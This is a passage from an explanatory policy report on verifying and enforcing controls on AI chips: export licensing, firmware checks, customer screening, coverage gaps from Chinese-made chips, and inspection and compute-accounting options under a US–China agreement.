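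Export licences can then make the feature a condition of sale. CNAS suggests basing the conditions on the destination and on how well the chip resists attack. It also recommends a public prize for finding security flaws in today's chips. Otherwise, attackers would be the first to test the chips' security, after the government had begun to rely on it.

While engineers work on better chips, BIS can build the register, attach firmware checks to new licences and learn how often chips in legitimate use fail them. If the March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act became law in December 2026, the Commerce Department could wait until December 2030 before requiring stronger mechanisms. CSIS gives anti-tamper features and throttling as examples. If every new chip had these mechanisms from that date and sales were still growing 2.5-fold a year, those chips would provide 84 per cent of computing power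 at the end of 2032.

Congress could ask for some of the preparatory work sooner. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would require the department to consult hardware, privacy and export specialists and report to Congress within 210 days of enactment. If the final law kept that deadline, the report would be due around July 2027.

### What chips can't take over

A chip can prove its own identity but not its user's, so companies would still have to find out who their customers are. Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters use specialist software to search company filings for hidden links to restricted buyers. They rate this as moderately effective, and note that it can check a customer before a sale but can't monitor them afterwards.

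It is harder to judge what a computing job is for. A chip with secure logs might show that a customer had trained a model of a certain size, but the same model could help design medicines or weapons. Exporters can check whether a customer's stated purpose fits its ordinary business, and cloud providers can be audited on how much computing capacity they supply to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of the first check as low and the second as medium. These are among the least reliable parts of enforcement, and better chips would do little to improve them. If smugglers could no longer hide a chip's location, they would have more reason to rent one under a false name.

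Someone also has to act when a chip stops responding. Avellar and Grunewald stress that their methods detect violations, which investigators then need to follow up. BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies by itself, but it needs the Justice Department and usually another government to arrest a person abroad. Ruei-Tsang Chang, the Super Micro manager charged in March 2026, was still a fugitive in December.

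Offline licensing could speed up the response in clear cases, such as a chip whose owner had admitted selling it to China, but officials would still have to decide the doubtful ones.

### Chips made outside the scheme

American law applies to nearly every advanced chip made outside China, but Chinese factories have no reason to add a control designed in Washington. China has received about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, including the chips it makes itself. If factories outside the scheme supplied 10 per cent of all new computing power, coverage could never pass 90 per cent. After three years in which total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, coverage would be 84 per cent, compared with 94 per cent if every new chip had the control.

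This gap would affect a safety rule from the beginning, but it hardly matters at first for American export enforcement, because enforcers don't need to check whether a Huawei chip in Shanghai was smuggled there. It would matter for export enforcement if Chinese companies began to export large numbers of chips, because a data centre in Malaysia could then avoid the American feature by changing supplier.

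Ansari warns that other countries may learn to make competitive chips before the technology is ready, since developing and deploying it would take five and a half to eight years on the estimates Ansari uses. The sources Ansari cites disagree about whether China is years or even decades away from making such chips or is approaching parity with recent Western designs. Firmware and add-on devices are safer investments in this respect because they could be in use while American and allied companies still dominated the market.

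### What an international agreement would add

An agreement between the United States and China could bring Chinese chips into the scheme. Each government would declare its chips and let the other check them, so the register would include Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. The agreement would also give inspectors access, which Scher and Thiergart think can often make up for missing technology.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work is what a government says it is, and that there is no undeclared work, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. The report describes six largely independent ways to gather evidence:

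- security features in the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

On-chip mechanisms could reveal the most about what a chip was doing, but each side would have to trust hardware that the other might have designed. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning a finished chip and comparing its layout with the published design, but this technique still needs research. Existing chips that weren't secure enough might have to be replaced.

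Using external devices would avoid replacing the chips, but if each device could monitor eight chips, covering the 7 million that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025 would take 875,000 devices. The two governments would also have to examine the devices together to make sure that none leaked secrets or missed violations.

Inspectors could also use "compute accounting", in which a data centre shows that its declared jobs account for nearly all the time its chips were available. A site with 20,000 H100s has about 175 million chip-hours in a year. If inspectors confirmed 95 per cent of them, 8.8 million would be unexplained, well short of the 69 million needed for 10^26 operations. But eight such sites together would have enough unexplained time for one secret run.

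Across the 38 million H100 equivalents expected by January 2027, the unexplained 5 per cent of computing time would be enough for about 240 runs. To leave enough for only one run, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.02 per cent of the time. No government controls the whole stock, and combining small amounts of time from thousands of sites would be slow and conspicuous. Even so, accounting that looks thorough at one site could leave a large gap across a country. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

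Regular inspections would reduce the protection that chips need under a treaty, even though the opponent would be a government with its own laboratories. Petrie and Aarne argue that, for checking how chips were used in the past, it is enough if tampering with many chips would leave visible evidence. A chip needs to disable itself under attack only if it has to enforce a promise about future use. Export enforcement cannot rely on visible evidence, because American inspectors cannot examine smuggled chips in Shanghai. In this respect, a treaty could work with simpler hardware than a remote off-switch for those chips.

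On-chip enforcement would still need much technology that doesn't exist. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty, such as secure metering and proof of how a developer trained a model, are also among the least mature. Baker and colleagues expect that both chip features and external devices could still be evaded until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology and could start much sooner, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

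Negotiations could add years to the time the engineering takes. Governments took almost four years from the start of serious talks on the International Atomic Energy Agency to agree its statute and bring it into force. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that a severe threat can make rivals cooperate much faster. If an AI disaster had that effect, the two governments would have to start with the chips already in their data centres and whatever devices and inspectors they had prepared.
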